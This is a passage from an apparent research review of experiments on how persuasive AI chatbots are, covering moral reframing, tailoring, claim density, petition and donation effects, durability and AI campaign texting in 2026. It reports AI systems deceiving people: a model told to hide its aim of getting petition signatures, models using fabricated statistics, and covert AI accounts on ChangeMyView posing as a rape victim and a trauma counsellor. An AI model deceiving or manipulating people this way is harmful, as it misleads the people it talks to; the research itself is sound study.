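The 2025 experiments also included a large test of moral reframing. Before each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to supply facts and evidence, tell stories, show that similar people agree, borrow the techniques of parliamentary debate, or draw the person out before arguing, as deep canvassers do. A "mega" instruction described all these strategies and let the model choose. The moral reframing instruction was to connect the policy with the listener's core moral values.

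Moral reframing came seventh. The table below compares each instruction with the basic one, first across all the studies and then for the third study, which used only large commercial models. For the third study, it also gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation.

| Instruction | Difference from basic, all studies (points) | Difference from basic, third study (points) | Claims per conversation, third study |
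|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose among all strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate techniques | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that others agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

A persuader choosing between these instructions would have done about 3 points better by asking for facts than by asking for appeals to values. Conversations with moral reframing still moved opinion by roughly 7.5 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, so this result does not mean that moral reframing backfired. Moral reframing was clearly less persuasive than the basic instruction only in the third study. In the three earlier rounds of conversations, its disadvantage ranged from 0.25 to 0.77 points and could have been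 due to chance.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of values either, because a chatbot told to talk about the listener's values also made about half as many factual claims as one with the basic instruction, and a tenth as many as one told to use facts. Its low rank may reflect the missing facts as much as the moral appeals. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. On that estimate, the smaller number of claims would explain about 0.7 of the 1.8 points by which moral reframing trailed in the third study.

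The chatbots also had no values questionnaire, so they had to infer each person's values from the conversation and, in some cases, from extra information about the person's opinions and politics. The researchers caution that strategies such as storytelling and deep canvassing may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people see it as less empathic, and that their results do not show these strategies to be weaker in general. Crabtree and colleagues' transcripts also suggest that a model told to appeal to each person's own values may keep returning to fairness.

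### The earlier dispute over microtargeting

Smaller experiments before these large ones had mixed results. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviews the trials to that date, which also varied in design. Some tested short texts and others tested conversations, and they compared the language model with experts, laypeople or other reference groups. One trial found GPT-4's messages more persuasive than those of experts such as political consultants, while another found Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, no more persuasive than laypeople.

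Trials disagree on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared political messages that GPT-4 wrote for particular recipients with generic ones. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the messages were broadly persuasive, but the tailored ones did not necessarily do better than good generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to fit a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or a moral foundation, influenced people more than messages not matched to the profile.

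Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both tailoring and conversation. Their AI-generated arguments changed attitudes, but neither customising the message nor letting people interact with the AI did much better than a single generic message. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring adds little, but they did find an advantage for conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion 6.1 points, and a chat with the same model moved it 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the chat's advantage over the model's own written message was 3.60 points. The conversations also let the models write much more than 200 words, so some of this advantage may come from the extra content and not from the exchange itself.

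#### What the 81.2% figure compares

The most striking evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in short debates. The researchers randomly varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had sociodemographic information about the participant, and how strongly people tended to feel about the topic. GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2%.

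The comparison is between personalised GPT-4 and human opponents who had no personal information, so it does not isolate the gain from personalising GPT-4. The earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives the results for each kind of opponent relative to that same human group.

| Opponent | Change in odds compared with a human without personal information | 95% confidence interval |
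|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% |
| Human with personal information | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% |

The 81.7% therefore combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without information isolates the gain from tailoring. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 gives about 1.50, or 50% higher odds with information.

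That difference is still large but very uncertain. The 2025 article originally reported it as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error in *Author Correction* and gave the gain as 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. They attribute the wide interval partly to the small number of people in each of the twelve conditions, about 75 on average.

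The effect also looks larger in odds than in probabilities. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%, which is how often the personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent when it and a human were not equally persuasive. The corrected figure converts to about 60% for GPT-4 with information against GPT-4 without it, where 50% would mean no gain.

The 2024 version concluded that personalised GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the ordinary one. The corrected results no longer support that conclusion, but they do not show that tailoring is useless either, since the interval includes effects far larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Even the two central estimates are hard to compare, because one study measures odds and the other measures points on a 100-point scale.

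#### Personal information combined with statistics

*Tailored Truths* (2025) suggests that personal information might help when combined with statistics. People either read an argument written by a human or a model, or debated a language model that used a simple approach, personal information, fabricated statistics, or both personal information and fabricated statistics. The model that used only personal information was less persuasive than either kind of written argument, while the one that combined it with fabricated statistics was the most persuasive.

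Perhaps personal information helps a model choose which evidence to present but cannot replace that evidence. The experiment does not establish this, because the mixed version also used several cooperating models, which may have improved its arguments in other ways.

The table below sorts these experiments by what their comparisons can show about tailoring.

| Experiment | Basis of the tailoring | Comparison | What it shows about the tailoring gain |
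|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | Moral questionnaire | No conversation | Nothing directly |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, advance information | Attitudes, reasons, demographics, politics | Same chatbots without the information | A gain of 0.43 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, moral reframing | Values inferred during the chat | Basic instruction | No gain, but the number of facts also changed |
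| Salvi and colleagues | Sociodemographic data | GPT-4 without the data | A possible gain, too uncertain to rule out zero |
| *Tailored Truths* | Personal information | Simple debate, written arguments | No gain from personalisation alone |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Recipients' characteristics | Generic messages | No reliable gain |
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profiles | Messages without the fit | A gain |
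| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and beliefs | Generic message | Little or no gain |

Only Crabtree and colleagues used a full questionnaire about each person's values to guide a conversation, but their experiment had no untailored chatbot for comparison. The experiments with the best comparisons mostly tailored to something other than values.

### Claim density as a rival explanation

Tailoring explains little of a chatbot's persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggested claim density as another explanation. Differences in the predicted number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, and for 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

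Hackenburg and colleagues examined this explanation more closely in a 2026 study that matched AI against human experts. In the first three experiments, British participants rated one of ten policy positions, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the position again. They were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

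| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. The AI outperformed them by 4.6 points, about ten times what personal information added in the 2025 experiments.

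The second experiment tested whether coaching could close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

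Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers then made the AI write about 55 words per message and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to +1.6.

The limits also cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by about half as much. In a linear fit across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

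On this account, an AI beats a champion debater by fitting many more facts into the same conversation, and how well it reads the listener matters little. The human conversations also suggest this. In 71% of them, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the 71% combines appeals to values with two other strategies.

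### Why the link between claims and persuasion is not proof

An R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence here than it appears, because it describes averages for 13 groups that differed in many ways. Elite debaters make more claims than online workers, but they probably also choose better arguments and answer objections more skilfully. If claims and skill rise together, the number of claims will predict persuasion even if skill causes much of it.

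Researchers randomised whether the AI was slowed down, so the result does show that speed and length matter. But shorter messages leave less room for explanations, examples, replies to objections and remarks about what the listener has said, as well as for claims. The lower ratings for feeling understood suggest that the AI also became less responsive. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary how many the AI makes while keeping length and speed the same.

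Some results also fit the explanation badly. The coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and persuaded no better. In the third of the 2025 studies, chatbots that appealed to other people's agreement made nearly three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, yet moved opinion 0.91 points less. Chatbots using debate techniques made about the same number of claims and moved opinion 1.16 points more than those with the basic instruction. The content of claims evidently matters as well as their number.

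Whether the claims are true seems to matter less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number (R² = 0.75), and listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it changed opinions no more than it did with the ordinary instruction to use facts.

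The 2026 study offers three possible reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim may add a little, listeners may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims may raise the chance that a listener hears the argument that suits them best. The data do not show which is right.

If the third reason is right, the gain from tailoring could be small even though people differ a good deal in what persuades them. In the example with arguments A and B, a persuader with room for only one argument could gain up to 2 points by learning which listeners preferred which. A chatbot that made both arguments to everyone might get the full 10 points from each listener without knowing anything about them, provided that the less suitable argument did no harm. Information gathered in advance would then add nothing.

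A real conversation with 37 claims may work in this way. In a discussion of immigration, a chatbot could bring up hospital staffing, tax revenue, the treatment of refugees, border control and family reunification in a few messages. A listener who cares about order will probably find something relevant, and so will one who cares about suffering. The conversation then fits both listeners' values without being tailored, because it covers so many values. If so, claim density and fit with values partly overlap as explanations.

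Tailoring should then help more in short messages. A text message or leaflet has room for only one or two arguments, so choosing the wrong ones weakens it more than it would a ten-minute chat. The moral reframing experiments that worked used articles of a few hundred words, each built around one or two values. Their results fit this idea, but could also be explained by Feinberg and Willer having chosen favourable issues.

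### Asking when tailoring works

Teeny and Matz (2024) responded to the disappointing results for microtargeting by arguing that researchers should ask when generative AI can improve personalised persuasion, rather than whether it can. The idea predates the dispute about chatbots, since *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) cites a 2021 proposal to make the same change in microtargeting research generally.

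An average effect close to zero can hide a larger effect on some listeners. Tailoring could produce an average gain of 0.43 points by helping everyone slightly, or by helping one listener in ten by more than 4 points and doing nothing for the rest. The meta-analysis of matching messages to motives found widely varying effects, so some conditions may well favour tailoring. Crabtree and colleagues accept that other experiments found little advantage for personalised messages, but think personalisation may matter more when it runs through a responsive dialogue than when a model applies it lightly.

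The 2025 experiments count against a simple version of that suggestion, because they tested personalisation in dialogues of several turns and still found an effect of less than a point. They leave open a narrower version, in which the chatbot knows the person's measured values and consistently argues from them. But if the question is when tailoring works, any failure can be blamed on the wrong conditions, so supporters of tailoring would need to name the favourable conditions before running the test.

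A suitable experiment would start by giving everyone a values questionnaire. Researchers would then randomly assign people to a control conversation or to one of four persuasive ones, which would combine two differences:

- **Basis of the argument:** the chatbot either argues from the person's own top values or uses the best general case for the policy.
- **Number of claims:** the chatbot makes either a few claims or many, with the same number in the tailored and general versions.

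The messages would have to be the same length and speed in all four versions. The general case should be the strongest found in earlier testing. Researchers would also need to check the transcripts to see whether the chatbot used the right values, as Crabtree and colleagues did after their experiment. Adding a group whose chatbot worked from somebody else's profile would show whether any benefit came from using the right values or just from talking about values.

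If making many claims substitutes for tailoring, the tailored version should be clearly more persuasive when the chatbot can make only a few claims, and little or no more persuasive when it can make many. If tailoring works by making people feel understood, the advantage should remain even with many claims. If tailoring adds nothing in either condition, the two explanations from the earlier example remain: either people respond to much the same arguments, or the chatbot chooses its arguments badly.

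*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* suggests an inexpensive way to examine the second possibility by asking a model to predict whether a person with given characteristics would find an argument convincing. That study used demographic characteristics, but researchers could do the same with values. If a model predicted people's reactions well and argued from the right values, but tailoring still didn't make it more persuasive, the most likely explanation would be that people with different values are persuaded by much the same things.

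## Whether the effects last, lead to action and appear outside experiments

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far asked people for a rating within minutes of the conversation, which is easiest because the participants are still present. Researchers who wait for months lose some of them, and researchers who want to record actions have to give people something real to do.

A campaign, however, wants votes, signatures or money, and a changed rating may not lead to any of these. Suppose one resident's support for a new housing estate rises from 30 to 40 out of 100. Average support goes up, but he still opposes the estate and will probably still vote against it. His neighbour already rates it at 85 but has never written to the council in favour, because nobody asked her to. A well-timed request could get her to write without changing her opinion.

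### Signing petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs, then chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as recycling.

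Everyone then rated the petition again and had the chance to sign it. To sign, they had to open a separate page, enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

| Outcome | First experiment, lead over control | Second experiment, lead over control |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | 12.8 percentage points | 19.7 percentage points |
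| Donated from their own study bonus | £0.08 | Not measured |
| Left money they had raised with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | 11.3 percentage points | Not measured |
| Gave the organisation a 25p allocation | Not measured | 6.1 percentage points |
| Clicked a button repeatedly to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | 2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The increase in clicks is no longer statistically significant without the petition about child poverty. The effects on signing are large, matching or exceeding those in many earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, though those experiments differed widely from one another.

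Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most also collected the most signatures, as they should have if people signed because their attitudes had changed. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation to explain. And because the correlations compare versions of the chatbot, they cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

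The findings about information are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In both experiments, the versions that people felt they had learned most from changed attitudes most (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not collect more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it increased signatures the least of the eight, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly firm commitments did so by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a model that could choose freely among all the strategies.

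An exploratory analysis suggests this is because attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The doorstep conversations about abortion may have worked similarly, since they had a clearer effect on voters' interest in taking action than on their attitudes.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare a tailored chatbot with an untailored one, so these results do not show the effect of tailoring. They warn that such comparisons may give different results for actions than for ratings. The 0.43-point gain in ratings from personal information therefore cannot predict how many extra signatures tailoring would bring. Tailoring might affect actions more than ratings, since a supporter who has not yet signed may need a personal reason to do it now. But the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their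 effect on signing, which suggests that the choice of appeal matters less than getting someone to talk and then asking them to act.

### Donations to Save the Children

The last experiment in the expert comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured an action. Participants texted, typically for about ten minutes, with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, or had a non-political chat. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from the firm AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

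The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus (about 21 pence per person) compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser (by 6.0 points), and those who donated gave more (by 12.9 points).

The AI clearly outperformed the canvassers, but the task was small. Participants could give at most £1 of the researchers' money, whereas AppcoUK's earlier donors had given about £36.50 each. The canvassers also had to type every answer from scratch because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can affect what people do with money than that a charity should replace its canvassers.

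### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone from the expert comparison to take a follow-up survey. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes rated their issues again.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation (points) | Effect five to ten months later (points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
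|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About a seventh of the AI's effect therefore remained, and its lead over the human persuaders shrank to 1.5 points. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

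The 1.9 points that remained count against one objection to this kind of experiment, that participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who was only being polite in November would have little reason to repeat the answer the following September. The AI's effect also kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the human persuaders' effect did. This is evidence against the idea that an AI overwhelms people with claims they reject once they have had time to think, since its effect would then have faded faster.

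How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A petition signature still counts after the signer loses interest, and a campaign that reaches voters two days before an election needs the effect to last only two days. A government that wants lasting support for a carbon tax needs the effect to last much longer. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but the follow-up did not test this.

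It is also unknown whether the effect of a tailored argument lasts longer than that of an untailored one. It might, because people may forget a statistic about hospital staffing but will still care about their families, and an opinion tied to family could last as long as that concern does. The closest evidence is discouraging. In the transgender-rights experiment, most of the tailored chatbot's lead had faded within a week, although an untailored chatbot's effect might have faded even faster.

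### AI texting in the 2026 US midterms

American campaigns began using AI for two-way text conversations with voters on a noticeable scale in 2026. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a human nearly always writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone answers. Convos, one company selling the service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trains its models on a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, and tells the campaign which questions and frustrations voters raise most often.

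CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that shortly before the midterms, a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI agents that record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had signed up about half that number.

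The best-documented case is a state court election in Wisconsin that April, several months before the midterms. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The first message identified the sender as a virtual assistant. Just over 10,000 people (about 0.9%) replied, according to figures the group gave Wisconsin Public Radio for its 2026 report *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*. Taylor won easily, but the published accounts mention no comparison group of undecided voters who received no texts, so it is unknown whether the conversations contributed.

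Other companies report higher response rates. Vector Political told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. The company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. This could be consistent with the reported response rate if each person received several texts, or if many of the responses were requests to stop. All these numbers come from companies or groups with an interest in the method, and they don't measure whether the conversations changed minds or votes.

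Some people in the industry doubt that AI can make political texting effective again. Jessica Alter, who chairs an organisation that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that texting worked until campaigns overused it. A voter in Ohio told Javaid that she received up to five political messages a day and could not tell who had sent them.

These services learn what individual voters want and use that to shape later messages, so they could be used for values-tailored persuasion. A campaign could measure the effect of tailoring by continuing the conversation with tailored messages for some voters and untailored ones for others, then comparing turnout or later survey answers.

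### The dispute over missing real-world effects

AI could outperform champion debaters and still have little visible influence on elections. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving of a quarter to a half is modest for a technology that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

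Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and concludes that success in experiments does not carry over to the real world. The argument rests on several observations:

- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet they lost heavily, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.
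- In one campaign that used AI texting, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded.
- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five of them, none of which gained a real audience. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

Tadepalli argues that experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants have agreed to pay attention, may not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default.

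The election results are good evidence that AI advertising did not win the midterms for the Republicans, but much weaker evidence about the effects of conversations. An advertisement cannot answer a voter's objections, and a polling error of four points has many possible causes and could easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The final polls would also already reflect any earlier persuasion by chatbots, so persuasion need not produce a late swing. The response rate is more informative. It shows that the process breaks down because most people never start the conversation.

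The experimenters largely agree. Hackenburg and colleagues list limited access to audiences, limited attention and existing attitudes among the barriers to large-scale influence, and note that it is hard to get people to chat for 14 minutes without paying them. Ben Tappin, who worked on both of their 2026 studies, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on how much a message persuades each person and too little on how many people it reaches.

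The disagreement is mainly about how reassuring the lack of visible effects is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to this than to the experiments, and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But Linch thinks experiments may understate what the models can do, because ethical rules limit what researchers may ask of them. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView that invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. These accounts changed minds at a rate that placed them in the 98th percentile of users, whereas contractors in an earlier OpenAI test had placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

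One test measured whether people changed their minds and the other collected ratings, so the gap between 78 and 98 may not reflect hidden ability. The Reddit users were at least unpaid and in their usual surroundings, but they had asked for counter-arguments, so the AI did not have to get their attention first.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon surpass the best human persuaders. Greater skill would not make more people answer a text message, but attention may stop being the obstacle because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company that wanted to influence its own users would not have to persuade them to start a conversation. So far the evidence that this would work is weak. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*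 barely changed people's opinions.

### Multiplying reach by effect

A strong effect per conversation can become very small when averaged across an electorate. The average shift among everyone a campaign contacts is roughly the share who converse, times the immediate effect, times the share of that effect that lasts.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1,000,000 people receive a text, roughly as in Wisconsin | 1,000,000 people |
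| Willingness to converse | 1% reply, and every reply leads to a full conversation | 10,000 conversations |
| Immediate effect | 12.9 points, as among the paid participants in the expert comparison | 0.129 points on average across everyone texted |
| Share retained | One-seventh, as after five to ten months | 0.018 points on average across everyone texted |

Two of these assumptions are optimistic about the AI's effect. If only 15% of those who reply have a conversation like the ones in the experiments, and the rest are unaffected, every result after the first row shrinks to 15% of its value. Voters who receive an unexpected text may also be harder to persuade than paid participants. The last assumption is too pessimistic for a campaign that texts people in the final weeks before an election, because more of the effect should remain then than after ten months.

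Converting rating-scale points into votes requires another assumption. Suppose each point of average shift changes one vote for every 100 people who talk to the AI. The campaign would then gain 1,290 votes if the election were held immediately, and about 180 if it were held ten months later. Neither gain would be noticeable in a poll or a statewide result, but 1,290 votes could decide a close local race.

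By the same arithmetic, if personal information about the voters added 0.43 points to each conversation, as in the 2025 experiments, it would bring in about 43 more votes on election day. Raising the reply rate from 1% to 1.04% would add slightly more. Tailoring might therefore win more votes if used in the first message, provided that an appeal to something the voter cares about made a reply more likely. Experiments that pay everyone to talk cannot measure this effect on replies.

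## What happens when the message fits the wrong values

A campaign that tailors its first message has to guess which value to appeal to before the voter has said anything, so some voters will receive an argument based on a value they don't share. The harm depends on whether the argument fails to interest them or conflicts with something they care about. If wrong guesses do enough damage, a campaign could do better by sending everyone the same neutral message, even if most of its guesses are right.

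### From matched to mismatched

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues describe a continuum on which a message should persuade more the better it supports a person's motives, meet more resistance the more it conflicts with them, and have little effect if it is neutral. The same message can fall at different points for different readers. A call to put selfish wishes aside may please an altruist but irritate someone who hoped to benefit from volunteering.

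Most experiments on matching compare only a matched message with a mismatched one, so they cannot show whether the first gained support or the second lost it. Without a neutral message, experiments that find no difference are also hard to interpret. In the two recent replications, for example, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the political gap on climate. Participants in the United States and Germany each read one of two messages, according to *Es braucht mehr als die richtigen Worte* (Fischer, 2026). One called for a liveable world for everyone, and the other for preserving unspoiled nature and a liveable environment for oneself and one's fellow citizens. Both messages may have persuaded people equally well, or neither may have persuaded anyone.

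### Two experiments with a neutral message

Both experiments in a 2025 paper by Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder included a neutral message. In the first, 689 American adults rated how much six motives for volunteering mattered to them, such as learning something, advancing a career or acting on their values. They then read about an imaginary visit to a recycling plant that was looking for volunteers.

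Every version of the text was favourable overall but mentioned some drawbacks. In six versions, the drawbacks conflicted with one of the motives. For example, current volunteers warned that the supervisor might give inaccurate information about the work, which would put off someone who wanted to learn. The neutral version mentioned only general drawbacks, such as most days being less pleasant than the tour.

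| Message | Average attitude (1–7) | Attitude compared with neutral | Intention to volunteer compared with neutral | Negative emotions compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.52 | – | – | – |
| Threatened a less important motive | 4.67 | −0.57 SD | −0.51 SD | +0.76 SD |
| Threatened a strongly held motive | 4.23 | −0.86 SD | −0.78 SD | +0.92 SD |

These effects are large, but they may be partly unrelated to motives. A specific warning about an unreliable supervisor could put off almost anyone more than a vague remark about unpleasant days. The difference between the last two rows, 0.29 SD in attitude, is better evidence of a mismatch effect because both groups read versions from the same set of six.

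Even that comparison is imperfect. Nearly 90% of participants rated acting on their values above their own average for the six motives, but only 18% did so for escaping their troubles, so the two groups read the six versions in different proportions. When the researchers looked at each motive separately, however, people whose strongly held motive was under threat responded less favourably in 32 of 36 comparisons, so differences between the texts probably do not explain the whole result.

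In the second experiment, which they preregistered, the researchers recruited 1,101 Americans spread evenly from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. They showed each participant one of three adverts for a fictional non-profit that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations between the police and local people. The liberal advert offered services such as education to people with criminal records, the conservative one promoted neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral one proposed meeting community leaders to design local programmes.

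People across the political spectrum responded to the neutral advert in much the same way. Moderate liberals, who scored 2 on a seven-point scale, rated the organisation only 0.07 SD higher after the liberal advert than after the neutral one, but 1.05 SD lower after the conservative advert. Without the neutral advert, the experiment would have shown a 1.12 SD gap between the matched and mismatched adverts, but not that almost all of it came from the mismatched advert lowering ratings.

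People responded clearly better to their own side's advert only near the ends of the political spectrum, which for conservatives meant a score of about 6.5 or more. Mismatched adverts did harm across much more of the spectrum. People who leaned even slightly conservative (a score of 5 or more) responded worst to the liberal advert.

Mismatched adverts also made people more willing to act against the organisation, for instance by withdrawing a donation or discouraging a friend from volunteering. According to the published coefficients, a strongly liberal person's intention to do so was about 1 SD higher after the conservative advert than after the neutral one. This is a form of backlash against the source, although the study measured only intentions. The experiment cannot show whether opinions reversed, because every participant saw an advert.

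### How accurate a guess has to be

These results make it possible to estimate when tailoring is worth the risk. Let b be the gain from a matched message and c the loss from a mismatched one, both compared with a neutral message. If a persuader guesses right with probability p, the expected result of tailoring is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Tailoring beats the neutral message when this is above zero, which happens when:

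p > c / (b + c)

In the invented example from the first section, guessing a person's values correctly gained 1 point and guessing wrong lost 4, so a persuader would have to guess right more than 80% of the time for a net gain.

For the non-profit experiment, let x be a person's political orientation in standard deviations from the sample average, with negative numbers for liberals. The published coefficients for attitude to the organisation give these differences from the neutral advert:

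- liberal advert: −0.26 − 0.29x
- conservative advert: −0.50 + 0.49x

| Person | Gain from a match (b) | Loss from a mismatch (c) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal (x = −1.69) | 0.23 SD | 1.33 SD | 85% |
| One SD to the liberal side | 0.03 SD | 0.99 SD | 97% |
| One SD to the conservative side | −0.01 SD | 0.55 SD | No accuracy is enough |
| Strongly conservative (x = 1.74) | 0.35 SD | 0.76 SD | 68% |

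Part of the matched advert's lead over the mismatched one comes from the harm the mismatched advert does, and that share also equals the accuracy needed. For a strongly liberal person, the lead is 1.56 SD and the conservative advert's harm accounts for 85% of it, so the accuracy needed is 85%.

Perfect knowledge of people's politics would not have helped much either, because both political adverts did worse than the neutral one among people in the middle. Suppose a campaign knows the politics of everyone in an audience spread evenly across the political scale. Sending each half its own side's advert would leave average attitudes about 0.04 SD lower than sending everyone the neutral advert. Sending the political adverts only to people they work better on, and the neutral one to the rest, would leave average attitudes about 0.06 SD higher.

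These estimates are rough because they assume that responses change linearly across the political spectrum, and because the required accuracy is sensitive to small errors in the gain. If the true gain for strongly liberal people were twice as large, at 0.46 SD, the required accuracy would fall from 85% to about 74%.

The results also come from adverts for one fictional charity, which described its goals in openly political terms. That may have made people feel the organisation belonged to the other side. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect mismatches to be weaker in moral reframing, because liberals and conservatives both hold all the moral values to some extent. For example, a purity argument may do little to persuade someone who cares mainly about fairness, but it need not offend them.

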